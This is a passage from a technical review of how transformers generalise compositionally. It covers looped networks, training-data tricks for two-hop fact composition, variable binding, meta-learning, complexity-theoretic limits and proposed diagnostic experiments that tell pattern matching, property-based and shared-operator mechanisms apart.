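The outcome of training also depends heavily on chance. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some looped networks tested on binary addition stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others collapsed just beyond the training lengths. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which failed consistently. Kohli and colleagues saw the same instability when starting from ordinary random weights. Of five networks trained with five loops, one could not use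 extra loops, one used them without deteriorating, and three used them but deteriorated to varying degrees. Their main results use an initialisation in which each layer at first passes its input on unchanged.

### Combining isolated facts without shared weights

Several methods help ordinary transformers to use isolated facts, and all of them work by changing the training.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples that map a bridge entity to itself, such as "Bob" → "Bob". They reasoned that training only on single facts does not require a network to link "Bob" as an output with "Bob" as an input. With these examples, a GPT-2-style transformer could answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training.

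Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified one-layer model, in which each input token adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible output:

1. The example "Bob" → "Bob" makes the token "Bob" raise the score of Bob.
2. The fact about Bob's workplace makes the token "Bob" also raise the score of the harbour.
3. The fact about Alice's son makes the token "Alice" raise the score of Bob.
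4. Training favours solutions in which tokens share the same pattern of scores, so "Alice" takes on the rest of Bob's pattern and also raises the score of the harbour.

The relations "son" and "workplace" then make workplaces more likely answers, so the model outputs the harbour. They proved that this works in the simplified model but fails without the identity examples.

Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model gets the right answer without identifying Alice's son. If Alice has a son, a boss and a neighbour who all work in different places, "Alice" raises the scores of all three workplaces. The relation "son" adds the same amounts to the workplace scores for every person, so in general it cannot pick out the right one. In both the simplified model and standard transformers, accuracy was nearly perfect with one possible first relation and fell steadily as the number rose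 to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the vector for "Alice, son" closer to the vector for "Bob", which suggests that those networks were moving towards a real two-step solution.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that two-hop reasoning requires identity examples, but only in a simplified setting with no two-hop questions in training. Looped networks and the next method both combine isolated facts without identity examples.

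*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) kept the two-hop questions about ordinary facts but also showed each individual fact in a second format, with a meaningless placeholder in front. For example, "Bob, workplace" also appeared as "placeholder, Bob, workplace". This puts "Bob" in the second position, where the network has to represent him when it answers "Alice, son, workplace". An ordinary eight-layer transformer then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly on a small graph of 200 entities and 20 relations.

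The details of the training data mattered a great deal:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the method failed. The ordinary facts had to appear in it too.
- When only some of the isolated facts appeared in it, accuracy was partial.
- When training contained no two-hop questions, the network could not answer any, even about ordinary facts. Identity examples did not rescue it in this case.

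On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose late in training and was still imperfect at the end. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to check.

It is also unclear why the placeholder works. The lower layers could look up the answer to "placeholder, Bob, workplace" as they do for the shorter version, so nothing obviously forces the upper layers to store a copy of the fact. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the common format leads the network to process both kinds of fact the same way, but they did not examine its internal vectors.

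Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate looping more directly by feeding the embeddings of single facts into the fifth layer of an ordinary eight-layer network, so that the upper layers had to learn the lookup. The network then correctly answered nearly all questions in which only the second fact was isolated. When both facts were isolated, it correctly answered only 4%, or 15% when they trained the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts. This fits the earlier suggestion that a second copy of the facts is not enough by itself.

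### What shared weights are needed for

A network can combine isolated facts without sharing weights across depth, as Venuto and Venuto showed. But every alternative needs either extra training examples designed for the purpose or direct access to the network's middle layers. A looped network can learn to combine facts from single facts and ordinary two-hop questions alone, provided that the entities involved were often bridge entities in training. For other entities, the shared weights can still perform the lookup, but the network does not give the lookup an input it can use.

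The case for looping is stronger for chains longer than those in training. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass only a looped network can extend its computation at test time, by running its shared layers more times. Success still depends on the number of training loops, the initial weights and stopping at the right time.

Looping also makes large models slow to train, because running the block N times multiplies the training computation by about N. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Loop the Loopies!* that using the same computation to train a larger ordinary model usually gives better results. But their looped model, with 20 billion parameters and two loops, overtook a 30-billion-parameter ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens of training. They matched the two by training time on the same hardware, but the looped model does about 1.4 times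 as much computation per token by the standard formula.

That comparison used general benchmarks, which do not isolate the ability to combine facts. The model also runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, instead of running the whole stack twice. Gao and colleagues found that this order eventually gave better scores than repeating the stack. But a lookup that takes several layers could not run again on its own result, because the network has finished with the earlier layers by the time the result is ready. Such a model shares weights across depth but does not gain the reuse that helps smaller looped networks with two-hop questions.

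## Borderline cases: do the three mechanisms overlap, and are there others?

Most of the experiments so far are designed to isolate one mechanism, using random tables, a single algebraic operation or facts that never appear in combinations. In less controlled tasks, a correct answer often fits two of the types that Chang and colleagues propose, and some successes don't fit any of them well.

### A swapped pair

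One borderline case is a two-hop task with 50 tokens in which the first step is commutative and the tables are otherwise random. If training includes (a, b, v) → q, the correct answer for the test input (b, a, v) is also q. A network that answers q may have inferred that the first step is commutative, or it may have learned only that (a, b) and (b, a) are interchangeable.

Whether swapping can explain the answer depends on what else the training set contains:

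| Also in training | Can swapping explain the answer? |
|---|---|
| (a, b, u) → p and (b, a, u) → p | Yes, through the shared context u |
| (b, a, u) → p and (c, d, u) → p; (c, d, w) → r and (a, b, w) → r | Yes, through a chain that passes "c, d" |
| (b, a, u) → p, with no chain of swaps to "a, b" | No |
| Nothing that begins "b, a" | No |

Removing every example that begins "b, a" is the safest choice, because the experimenter then doesn't need to know how many shared contexts the network requires or worry about accidental agreements. If f1 and f2 are the same function, the experimenter must also remove examples in which the first step gives b and the third token is a, since they reveal the same table entry.

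Training must also show many other pairs in both orders, or nothing in the data suggests commutativity. For example, fifty tokens make 1,225 pairs of different tokens, and an experimenter could show 1,000 pairs in both orders and the other 225 in only one. Swapping could not then explain success on the 225 missing orders.

### An ignored input

Now suppose that the first step ignores x2, and that 49 of the 50 tokens occur in the second position during training but z never does. Swapping can cover the 49 tokens but not z. A network that relies on the data to answer (a, z, v) has to generalise from "these 49 tokens make no difference" to "no token makes a difference".

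That inference could be wrong, because z might be the one token that matters. Swapping is also a guess, since it assumes that two fragments that agreed in a few contexts will agree in all of them. Swapping extends what the network has learned about familiar fragments to new contexts, while a property lets it handle a fragment that did not appear in that position during training.

### Two steps that use the same function

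The statement f1 = f2 means that f1(x, y) = f2(x, y) for every x and y. Commutativity has the same form, f(x, y) = f(y, x) for every x and y, so one could call f1 = f2 a property of the task. Both also roughly halve what a network has to store. In the first version of their paper, Chang and colleagues suggest a similar link by describing properties and shared operators as two possible ways to compress a task.

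They distinguish commutativity, which concerns a single function, from sharing, which concerns the same function in two places. Some cases fall between the two. If f2(x, y) = f1(y, x), for example, the second step is the first with its inputs reversed, and a network that uses this needs both an entry it learned at the first step and a rule about order. Inverse relations such as "husband of" and "wife of", the subject of the reversal curse, also link two functions, although Chang and colleagues class the use of inverses as property-based.

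### Where the evidence comes from

A workable way to settle such cases is to look at the evidence that justifies the prediction:

| Prediction | Evidence that justifies it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| (b, a, v), when "a, b" and "b, a" have agreed in another context | These two pairs | Pattern matching |
| (b, a, v), when no example begins "b, a" | Other pairs, seen in both orders | Property-based |
| (a, z, v), when z never occurred in second position | The 49 other tokens that made no difference there | Property-based |
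| 7 + 4 at the second step, seen only at the first | The same entry at another position | Shared-operator |

This criterion doesn't give a single answer when the data support a prediction in two ways, as in the first row if training also includes many other pairs in both orders. Then only intervening on the network or changing its training data can show which evidence the network used.

Sometimes the data contain no relevant evidence. A network designed to ignore order gives the same answer to "b, a" as to "a, b", even if training never showed a pair in both orders. The justification for treating them alike then comes from the network's designer.

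Sharing also draws on two kinds of evidence. The value of 7 + 4 comes from the first step, but we expect the same value at the second step because other entries agreed at both steps or because the two steps share weights. The last row of the table therefore also involves some evidence about whole functions.

### One task, several decompositions

A further difficulty is that a task doesn't come labelled with its steps. In the digit-adding task, f1 and f2 are the same function. Define two others:

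- g1(x, y) = 9 minus the last digit of x + y
- g2(s, z) = the last digit of (9 − s) + z

For the input (2, 5, 4), g1 gives 2 and g2 then gives 1, the same answer as before. Together, g1 and g2 give the same answer as f1 and f2 on every input, even though g1 differs from f1 and g2 differs from f2. Any of the 3,628,800 ways to relabel the ten possible intermediate states works equally well.

So examples that show only inputs and final answers can't establish that the two steps are the same. A learner that prefers short descriptions would still choose the version with one table. If training also includes the first step on its own, as with the atomic facts in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the intermediate states have fixed names and one can check whether f1 = f2.

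The first step is still commutative after relabelling, because g1 doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. But 0 is no longer an identity, since g1(0, y) is 9 − y, not y. Relabelling doesn't affect coverage, because coverage depends only on inputs and final answers.

Chang and colleagues raise this problem, citing 2019 work by Francesco Locatello and colleagues on how one data set can have several valid decompositions. They expect most tasks to mix the types, so they advise researchers to look for the dominant mix when a case is ambiguous. They add that it is unclear how networks handle real data sets that contain many kinds of structure at once.

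### Variable binding

Chang and colleagues also suspect that the three mechanisms are not enough. In the first version of their paper, they say that none of them solves variable binding, the problem of attaching values to placeholders so that a rule can apply to any value. They cite Fodor and Pylyshyn and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for the argument that networks without explicit binding can't be fully systematic. The revised version still lists variable binding among the mechanisms that future methods might need.

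The three mechanisms may not cover the rule "say the word twice". Suppose a network is trained on 49 words, with examples such as "dog" → "dog dog", and is then given a fiftieth. Different words always give different outputs, so one word can't be swapped for another without changing the answer. Commutativity helps a network when another table cell holds the same answer, but here no other cell does, so the network must build the answer from the new word.

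Negation is similar. Chang and colleagues note that a pure pattern matcher could never conclude from finitely many examples that, for every statement p, "not p" is false whenever p is true.

Both rules are property-based when classified by source of evidence, since the 49 other words support the doubling rule. The identity property, x + 0 = x, also requires the network to carry a new value through to the output, and Kvinge and colleagues found that their networks couldn't do this for a missing number. Binding is therefore better seen as an ability that some properties require than as a fourth source of evidence.

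Binding seems to be separate from operator sharing. In *Assign and Add*, the network could add long before it could find every variable's number. Chang and colleagues similarly think that going from two hops to three only requires repeating an operation, while replacing a noun with a noun phrase may require explicit binding. Moisio and colleagues' results are some evidence against the need for explicit binding, because ordinary small transformers learned to handle unfamiliar noun phrases in subject position once the training data were varied enough.

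Ordinary transformers can also learn some forms of binding. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a transformer trained on short programs that set variables to numbers or to other variables. To give a variable's value, the network had to follow up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. It first predicted numbers at random, then used a crude rule that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to trace the chain. Nothing in its design was specific to binding. So the old argument doesn't show that networks can't bind variables, though the study leaves open how far a learned form of binding extends.

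### One routing rule for many functions

The most detailed picture of learned binding comes from Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*. An earlier abstract of the work, *Circuit mechanism for compositional induction in transformer*, called the behaviour compositional induction. They trained a small transformer on 10,000 miniature tasks. Each one defines a few symbols as colours, shows what a few functions do, and asks for a new combination. For example:

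- A is red, B is blue and D is pink.
- "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink.
- What does "A S B" give?

The answer is blue, red, blue. By removing parts of the network and tracing what each contributed, Tang and colleagues found that it works in three steps:

1. **Unbind.** In the example, pink belongs to the third symbol and blue to the first, so the output pattern is third, first, third.
2. **Rebind.** In the question, the first symbol is red and the third is blue.
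3. **Produce.** Reading off third, first, third gives blue, red, blue.

The network scored 94% on 2,000 new tasks. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two question symbols inside the network, the component that picks the next colour shifted its attention to the other colour, as the account predicts. Accuracy fell only to 76%, apparently because other components perform the same function in parallel. Random shuffles of the position information had no such systematic effect.

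Probes trained to identify which function was in use did no better than chance. The network apparently reads the pattern from the example each time instead of storing what a function means. A second network with three layers in each half, trained on longer outputs, developed a similar circuit.

The test tasks were arguably only partly new. Functions of two inputs had outputs of two to five colours, so there are at most 60 possible patterns, and all of them probably appeared many times in training. The new element was the combination of a pattern with particular symbols and colours. The circuit also relies on the function symbol coming second, so accuracy fell to chance when Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" in place of "A S B".

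This success doesn't fit neatly into the taxonomy. "A S B" and "B S D" give different outputs, so this isn't a swap of equivalent fragments. One routing procedure serves every function, which resembles a shared operator, but the functions themselves differ. The answer is justified by the example in the prompt together with thousands of other functions that all acted on positions, whatever symbols filled them. The criterion therefore needs other functions of the same family as a fourth source of evidence.

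### Learning from many small tasks

One form of meta-learning trains a network on a stream of small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni (2023) used it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, with 100,000 tasks that each had their own randomly generated grammar. The weights stay fixed during testing, and the network has to work out each new grammar from examples in its input.

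They gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 examples to study and 10 questions. People gave the answer that follows from the grammar 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when they sampled its answers. On questions that needed longer outputs than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are similar partly because the training included human-like mistakes at about the rate people made them.

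Meta-learning also nearly eliminated some well-known failures. The table compares error rates on SCAN and COGS with those of the same design trained in the usual way:

| Test | Usual training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" seen only on its own | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words in 18 kinds of sentence | 6.08% | 0.87% |

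For these tests, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between tasks, so a network can't rely on a stored meaning for "jump" and has to learn how any verb combines with words such as "twice". The meta-learned network got everything wrong on longer SCAN outputs and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

Lake and Baroni acknowledge that, although a test item can be unlike the examples in its own task, the task as a whole has to resemble the training tasks.

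Goodale and Mascarenhas found that this resemblance can be narrow. They tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on answers that follow the grammar. In training, every function gave an output of two to eight colours, and the network couldn't learn functions that output a colour nine times or just once. It failed even when the examples included the answer. When they retrained the network without functions that output four colours, it couldn't reliably apply those either, although its training included functions with shorter and longer outputs.

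A network that scanned the example's output one position at a time, like the circuit Tang and colleagues found, should have handled length four. Perhaps the larger network's procedure depends partly on the lengths it was trained on.

The choice of colours also affected accuracy, though it shouldn't have. On one question, accuracy was 76% when the colour that the examples had shown only on its own was red, and 41% when it was yellow. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports that the meta-learned network failed on several compositional examples. Neither finding shows that people would do better on the same questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that they would, but didn't test people.

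Meta-learning is a way of training, not a mechanism. Like data augmentation and looping, it makes a mechanism more likely. Evidence from other tasks suggests that it encourages binding.

### A limit from complexity theory

Lake and Baroni explain the complete failures on longer outputs and new structures as failures of productivity, the ability to handle ever more complex expressions, which they distinguish from systematicity. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* that full productivity is beyond standard transformers in principle.

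Wei starts from two postulates. One is that expressions consist of parts combined by a finite set of operations, which here act on a finite set of values. The other is that generalisation means giving the right value for every expression, however deep. An example is "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", which is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Working out the truth value of such sentences is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.
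2. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰, a class for circuits of fixed depth whose gates can count.
3. According to a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues, chain of thought doesn't lift this limit for what a transformer can learn and extend to longer inputs, if its vocabulary is finite and its position encoding standard.
4. Complexity theorists generally assume, but have not proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰.

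If all this holds, no such transformer can learn to evaluate every sentence of this kind. It may evaluate them correctly up to some depth, but it must fail on infinitely many longer inputs, and Wei calls the function it learns a mirage of the real rule.

The argument doesn't apply to a fixed number of steps. A large enough network could store every answer to any finite test, including tests of two-hop questions, unseen pairs of digits and "jump twice". Wei points out that, for the same reason, no benchmark score can show that a network has learned the unbounded rule. COGS, for example, trains on nesting up to depth 2 and tests only up to depth 12.

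Difficulty also depends on the operation. The counting shortcut for parity works for deeply nested sums modulo 10 too, so an algebraic property can bring an unbounded task back within TC⁰.

The postulate of unbounded depth is easy to dispute, since people struggle with even three levels of one common kind of nesting. Wei defends it by arguing that benchmark designers set out to test competence, not human performance, and that the rules have no natural cut-off.

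The argument also does not apply to systems in which a programmer writes some of the rules. In AM-Parser, a neural network predicts which words combine and by which operation, and a hand-written program computes the result. It scored 70.8% on SLOG, against 40.6% for ordinary transformers. Wei considers the comparison unfair because AM-Parser never has to learn the hard part.

Even if the training data includes every entry in the tables for "and", "or" and "not", and a network learns them all, it may have too few layers to apply them at every level of a deeply nested sentence. The limit is therefore on computation rather than evidence. It applies most directly to shared operators, which help with deep expressions only if the network can apply them as often as the depth requires.

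A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops has the same limit, because it is equivalent to an ordinary transformer with more layers. If the number of loops grows with the depth of the input, the theorem by Kraus and colleagues does not apply, but Wei leaves open whether training would find the right solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024) suggest that training favours functions that are less sensitive to small changes in the input, but the truth value of a deeply nested sentence can depend on a single word.

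## Tests that tell the three mechanisms apart

In the first version of their paper, Chang and colleagues proposed three diagnostics for their taxonomy but left them as future work. The first removes training examples to find where coverage ends, the second probes whether a network recognises a property such as commutativity without explicit training on it, and the third compares networks with shared and independent weights. Each diagnostic needs a control, because a network can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the mechanism being tested.

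### Removing the evidence for a swap

To test for pattern matching, the experimenter picks an unseen input that lies inside coverage and that a trained network gets right. The experimenter then removes the training examples that cover it, trains a new network on the rest and tests the input again. If networks of this kind rely on pattern matching, accuracy on that input should fall to chance, while accuracy on inputs whose covering examples were kept should stay the same.

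Frequency is the most likely cause of a false positive, and it also complicates the finding that inputs with more shared contexts generalise sooner. Removing examples makes some fragments rarer, so the control is a second training set in which those fragments are equally rare but keep their shared contexts.

Pruthi and colleagues took a similar precaution, keeping the total amount of data constant while they varied how many test chains had an equivalent in training. In one experiment they built 720 classes of seven equivalent chains and always assigned 576 to training and 144 to testing. To share a class between the two sets, they exchanged half of its chains. Accuracy still rose strongly with the proportion of shared classes.

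### Probing for a property

To test for commutativity, the experimenter trains the network on many pairs in both orders and some in only one, then tests it on the missing orders. A network that has inferred commutativity should get them right. The most likely false positive is a pair that did occur in both orders in training, which the network can answer by ordinary pattern matching.

Scoring how often a network gives the same answer to both orders of a sum can also produce a false positive, because a correct lookup table always gives both orders the same answer. Kvinge and colleagues therefore compared the two orders of a sum with unrelated sums that have the same answer, such as 20 + 30 and 10 + 40. After the first few epochs, agreement between unrelated sums dropped much further than agreement between the two orders, and it recovered more slowly. Kvinge and colleagues take this as a sign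 that the networks handle order by a separate mechanism. The first epochs are uninformative because a barely trained network gives nearly every question the same answer.

The network's design matters too, because a transformer represents "3, 5" and "5, 3" similarly even before training. Kvinge and colleagues also trained plain networks without attention, whose inputs for the two orders have nothing in common. Success in such a network is better evidence that it learned commutativity from the data.

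The table should have no other regularity that the network could use. The code for *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) builds such a table from the addition table for a fixed modulus. It shuffles the answers above the diagonal, copies them to the mirrored cells below, and shuffles the diagonal separately so that every answer stays equally common. The result is commutative but fails the associative law for most triples, so a network can't get the missing orders right by learning to add.

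### Sharing or separating the weights

Chang and colleagues describe this as a comparison between shared and independent weights "across positions". A transformer already shares its weights across positions, so for a two-hop task the useful comparison is across depth. The experimenter trains an ordinary network and a looped one on the same data, including some facts that never serve as the second step of a training question. If the looped network uses the same lookup for both steps, only that network should be able to use these facts at the second step.

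Sharing weights can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to reuse, for example because the network has fewer weights to memorise with. One control is to match the networks in size and in computation, as *Loop, Think, & Generalize* did by comparing its two-loop network with ordinary networks of four and eight layers. Another is to repeat the comparison on a task whose two steps use different functions. If looping helps equally there, the gain doesn't come from reusing an operation.

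An ordinary network can also pass the test. Venuto and Venuto trained one to combine isolated facts by also showing it each fact behind a placeholder, and conclude that the usual failure is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. Their network may have stored a second copy of each fact instead of sharing one copy. The training data should therefore show each fact in only one format.

A failure is also ambiguous. For example, the looped network that Fu and colleagues trained on two separate graphs failed even though it had learned the second lookup, because it could not give that lookup a usable input.

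### A worked design on 50 tokens

All three diagnostics can use the same task, such as the two-hop task t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3) with 50 tokens, built in three versions.

In version A, f1 is a random table. Each column of f2 holds the answers for one third token and is a shuffled list of all 50 tokens. For a given third token, two pairs therefore have the same answer only if they share an intermediate state. Shuffling the columns also keeps chance accuracy at 2%. In a plain random table, the most common answer in a column typically occurs about four times, so a network that ignored the first two tokens could score about 8%.

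The experimenter reserves five third tokens and chooses three groups of 50 first-step pairs. Each group has one pair for every intermediate state:

- Linked pairs occur in training with five ordinary third tokens each.
- Isolated pairs occur only with the five reserved third tokens.
- Absent pairs never occur.

The other 2,350 pairs occur only with the 45 ordinary third tokens, in 30,000 randomly drawn examples. A linked pair shares at least three contexts with about seven other pairs that have the same state. An isolated pair occurs as often as a linked pair but shares no context with any other pair that has its state.

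The test combines pairs from each group with ordinary third tokens they have not appeared with before. Inputs with an isolated pair count as in-distribution by the usual test but lie outside coverage, and the published random-table experiments contain almost no such inputs. Even a person who knew the task had two steps could only guess the answers for them.

The experimenter can then extend coverage by replacing the reserved tokens of the isolated pairs with ordinary ones, one at a time. After one replacement, an isolated pair shares a context with about 13 others that have the same state. The number of replacements at which accuracy jumps gives a rough estimate of k, the amount of evidence the network needs.

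Version B keeps this kind of f2 but makes f1 commutative. Fifty tokens form 1,225 pairs of different tokens. Training again uses 30,000 examples, in which 1,000 of these pairs appear in both orders, 175 in one order and 50 in neither. The test set has about 2,400 inputs of the form (b, a, v), where training contained (a, b, v) but no example that begins "b, a". As a control, every network should score 2% on the same split with an ordinary random f1.

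In version C, both steps use the same random table f. The training data contains 2,450 of the table's 2,500 entries as separate facts, such as (x1, x2) → f(x1, x2), along with two-hop examples. Of these facts, 250 never serve as the second step of a two-hop example in training, and the test uses them in that position. The other 50 entries never appear in training in any form.

Version C needs a plain random table. With shuffled columns, about six answers per column would be missing from the second step in training, and a network could guess among them correctly about one time in six. With a plain random table, though, a network that knew only the most common answer for each last token could reach about 8%, so a score slightly above 2% means little in this version.

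The table gives predictions, not results. Each column describes a network that relies on only one mechanism, and "high" means close to 100% after enough training.

| Version | Held-out items | Pattern matching (predicted) | Property-based (predicted) | Shared operator (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random tables | Linked pair, new third token | high | 2% | 2% |
| A | Isolated pair, ordinary third token | 2% | 2% | 2% |
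| A | Absent pair | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| B: commutative f1 | Missing order of a pair seen in the other order | 2% | high | 2% |
| B | Pair seen in neither order | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| C: f1 = f2, with separate facts | New combination of facts used at both steps | high | 2% | high |
| C | Second step seen only as a separate fact | 2% | 2% | high |
| C | Second step never seen | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The rows with 2% in every column are there to catch mistakes. If a network does well on absent pairs in one of these rows, the training data must contain a clue that the experimenter overlooked.

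Each version needs an ordinary network and a looped one. In versions A and B, looping should make little difference. In version C, the looped network should succeed on facts seen only separately, while the ordinary one should do little better than guessing. Version C shouldn't rely on questions whose first step appeared only as a separate fact, because ordinary transformers eventually answer those too.

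Wrong answers can also be informative. If the experimenter runs version C with a different table for the second step but still trains on separate facts from f1, a network that wrongly reuses its first lookup will answer f1(b, x3), where b is the intermediate state. Random guessing would give that answer only about 2% of the time.

### Functions in separate groups: CTL++

An older benchmark, *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022), controls what a network can infer from one group of items about another. It uses chains of functions on eight symbols. Each function is a random one-to-one mapping, and "d a b 3" means that b acts on 3, then a on the result, then d. It splits the functions into groups and restricts which groups can follow each other in training.

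In variant R, every training chain stays within one of two groups, and the test chains alternate between them. In variant A, the training chains alternate and each test chain stays within one group. Both training sets also include functions applied on their own, so a learner that knows what each function does to each symbol can work out every test answer. The table shows average accuracy over 25 runs, where guessing gives 12.5%.

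| Network | Variant R | Variant A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM that reads in both directions | 100% | 95% |
| Transformer with shared layers | 75% | 21% |
| Neural data router, a modified transformer | 75% | 34% |

All three networks were essentially perfect when the test chains followed the training pattern. Results on variant R varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Only 20% of the transformer runs and 32% of the router runs scored above 95% on variant R, and none did on variant A.

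Pattern coverage predicts this difficulty. Suppose "b 3" and "a 5" both give 6, but a and b belong to different groups. No function follows both fragments in training, so they share no context. A network that applied each function in the same way wherever its input came from would not need a shared context. The transformer in these tests had layers with shared weights, so weight sharing was again not enough to guarantee that a network reuses its functions.

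To find out why some runs of the router failed, Csordás and colleagues compared the vectors that different functions produce when they output the same symbol. In one failed run, the vectors for 6 formed two separate clusters, one for each group of functions. The functions in one group had therefore never received the other group's version of 6 as input. In successful runs, each symbol had a single representation.

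Variant S adjusts how much evidence connects groups of functions. It has two paths, each with a first-stage and a second-stage group, and a shared group that can follow either first stage. In training, only the shared group connects the paths, and functions never occur alone. The test combines a first-stage function from one path with a second-stage function from the other. If the shared group is empty, nothing encourages the network to represent a symbol the same way on both paths.

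The experimenters varied the number of shared functions and the number of symbols that both paths passed to each of them. The router reached 100% only when 16 of 32 functions were shared and both paths passed on 6 of the 8 symbols, or about 12 shared functions per symbol. Because the functions are one-to-one, a single shared function would prove that two fragments lead to the same symbol. The networks therefore needed far more evidence than an ideal pattern matcher, and Csordás and colleagues consider the amount unrealistic for real-world data.

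They also warn that a perfect score on CTL++ may be necessary for systematic generalisation but is not sufficient. Some models that solved the original version of the task failed other tests, such as one with nested lists of operations.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Even in a careful design, some correct answers fit two mechanisms, such as those for new combinations of familiar facts in version C. Uncontrolled tests leave more answers ambiguous. In the in-context algebra task from Todd and colleagues, a network could answer about 90% of the questions by copying when a sequence contained 200 facts, and 45% when it contained 50. An overall accuracy score on long sequences would mostly measure copying. Accuracy during training doesn't identify the mechanism either, since He and colleagues found that it can rise late, as in grokking, without the expected two-step circuit.

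Internal vectors give a separate check because the three versions of the worked design predict different patterns in them. In version A, the vectors of linked pairs should join the cluster for their intermediate state, while those of isolated pairs should not. In version B, the vector for "b, a" should fall in the same cluster as the one for "a, b", even though no training example began "b, a". In version C, the vector that the first step produces for a state should resemble the one the network uses when the same token arrives as input.

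Clusters show what information the network holds, but not whether it uses it. For that, the experimenter has to swap vectors between runs. The bridge-entity swaps by Zhang and colleagues are a good model because they had two controls:

- Replacing the bridge entity's vector with random noise hurt accuracy, so the network was not simply ignoring that position.
- They also replaced the vector for the second relation with one from a question that has a different answer. The network therefore could not have read the right answer from information already stored there.

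In version C, a swap between positions would test operator sharing directly. Suppose the first step gives the token 7. The experimenter copies the vector for 7 from the end of that step and uses it to replace the first token's vector in a run on the separate fact (7, c). If the network uses one lookup for both steps, the answer should still be f(7, c). If it has a separate lookup for each step, the copied vector may be in a format that the other lookup can't use. A failed swap is less conclusive than a successful one, because a shared lookup can also fail on an unfamiliar format, as in the experiment by Fu and colleagues.

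Zhang and colleagues found another sign of separate lookups. They fitted a linear map from the vectors in layer 5 of their ordinary network to those in the last layer. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers only translate a finished answer into an output. It was much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had a lookup to do.

### Representational homomorphism

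An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, proposed a single number that measures how well a network's vectors follow the structure of a task. A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation. Raising 2 to a power is an example, because 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ = 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ, so adding the inputs multiplies the outputs. If a network had this kind of structure, it could compute the vector for "jump twice" from the vectors for its parts, using an operation that works for every verb.

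The homomorphism error measures how far a layer falls short of this:

HE = average of d(Φ(e1 ∘ e2), Φ(e1) ⋆ Φ(e2))

Here Φ(e) is the network's vector for expression e, ∘ joins two expressions, and d is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The operation ⋆ is a small function fitted to the network's vectors. An and Du fitted three types and averaged their errors, with separate measurements for modifiers such as "twice" and connectors such as "then".

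One study trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs, far more than the training commands had. The study calls this test out-of-distribution, but it mainly measures generalisation to longer commands, unlike the out-of-distribution tests on random tables.

| What they changed | Accuracy on long commands | Modifier error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | 40–60%, with little change | almost no change |
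| Training commands with one verb | 35–47% | 0.015–0.018 |
| Training commands with up to two, three or four verbs | 40–60% | 0.005–0.007 |
| No noise words in training | about 47% | about 0.002 |
| 15 noise words in training | about 42% | about 0.012 |

Across the noise levels, a curve based on modifier error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). But accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and adding noise may affect modifier error and accuracy separately.

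An and Du also tested causation by adding the modifier error to the training loss. The modifier error fell sharply (p = 0.00011), and so did the connector error (p = 0.001), although the new term did not target it. Accuracy also rose (p = 0.023), but the tests used only five random seeds, so the accuracy result is suggestive at best.

The definition of the target is a more serious weakness. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". In the version they used for training, ⋆ receives both vectors, so it could reach zero error in any network just by averaging them. A low error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network composes anything. The squared error also shrinks if the network just makes its vectors shorter.

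The idea could still help with version C of the worked design. An experimenter could fit ⋆ to table entries at the first step, using the network's own vector for the intermediate state as the target. The error on the same entries at the second step would then show whether one operation describes both steps. A low error at the first step alone wouldn't distinguish the mechanisms, because a pattern matcher with clean clusters could also have a low error there.

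### Studies that vary more than one mechanism

No published study appears to have run all three diagnostics together. Some recent experiments combine two of them or change two relevant factors at once.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a joint test of pattern matching and shared operators. They kept facts out of one or both steps of the training questions and trained ordinary and looped networks on the same kind of data. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* makes a similar comparison. Neither study tests for property-based generalisation, because neither includes a commutative or otherwise regular function.

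Todd and colleagues removed the facts their network could copy and tested several properties in one design, but they didn't vary whether the network shared weights across depth.

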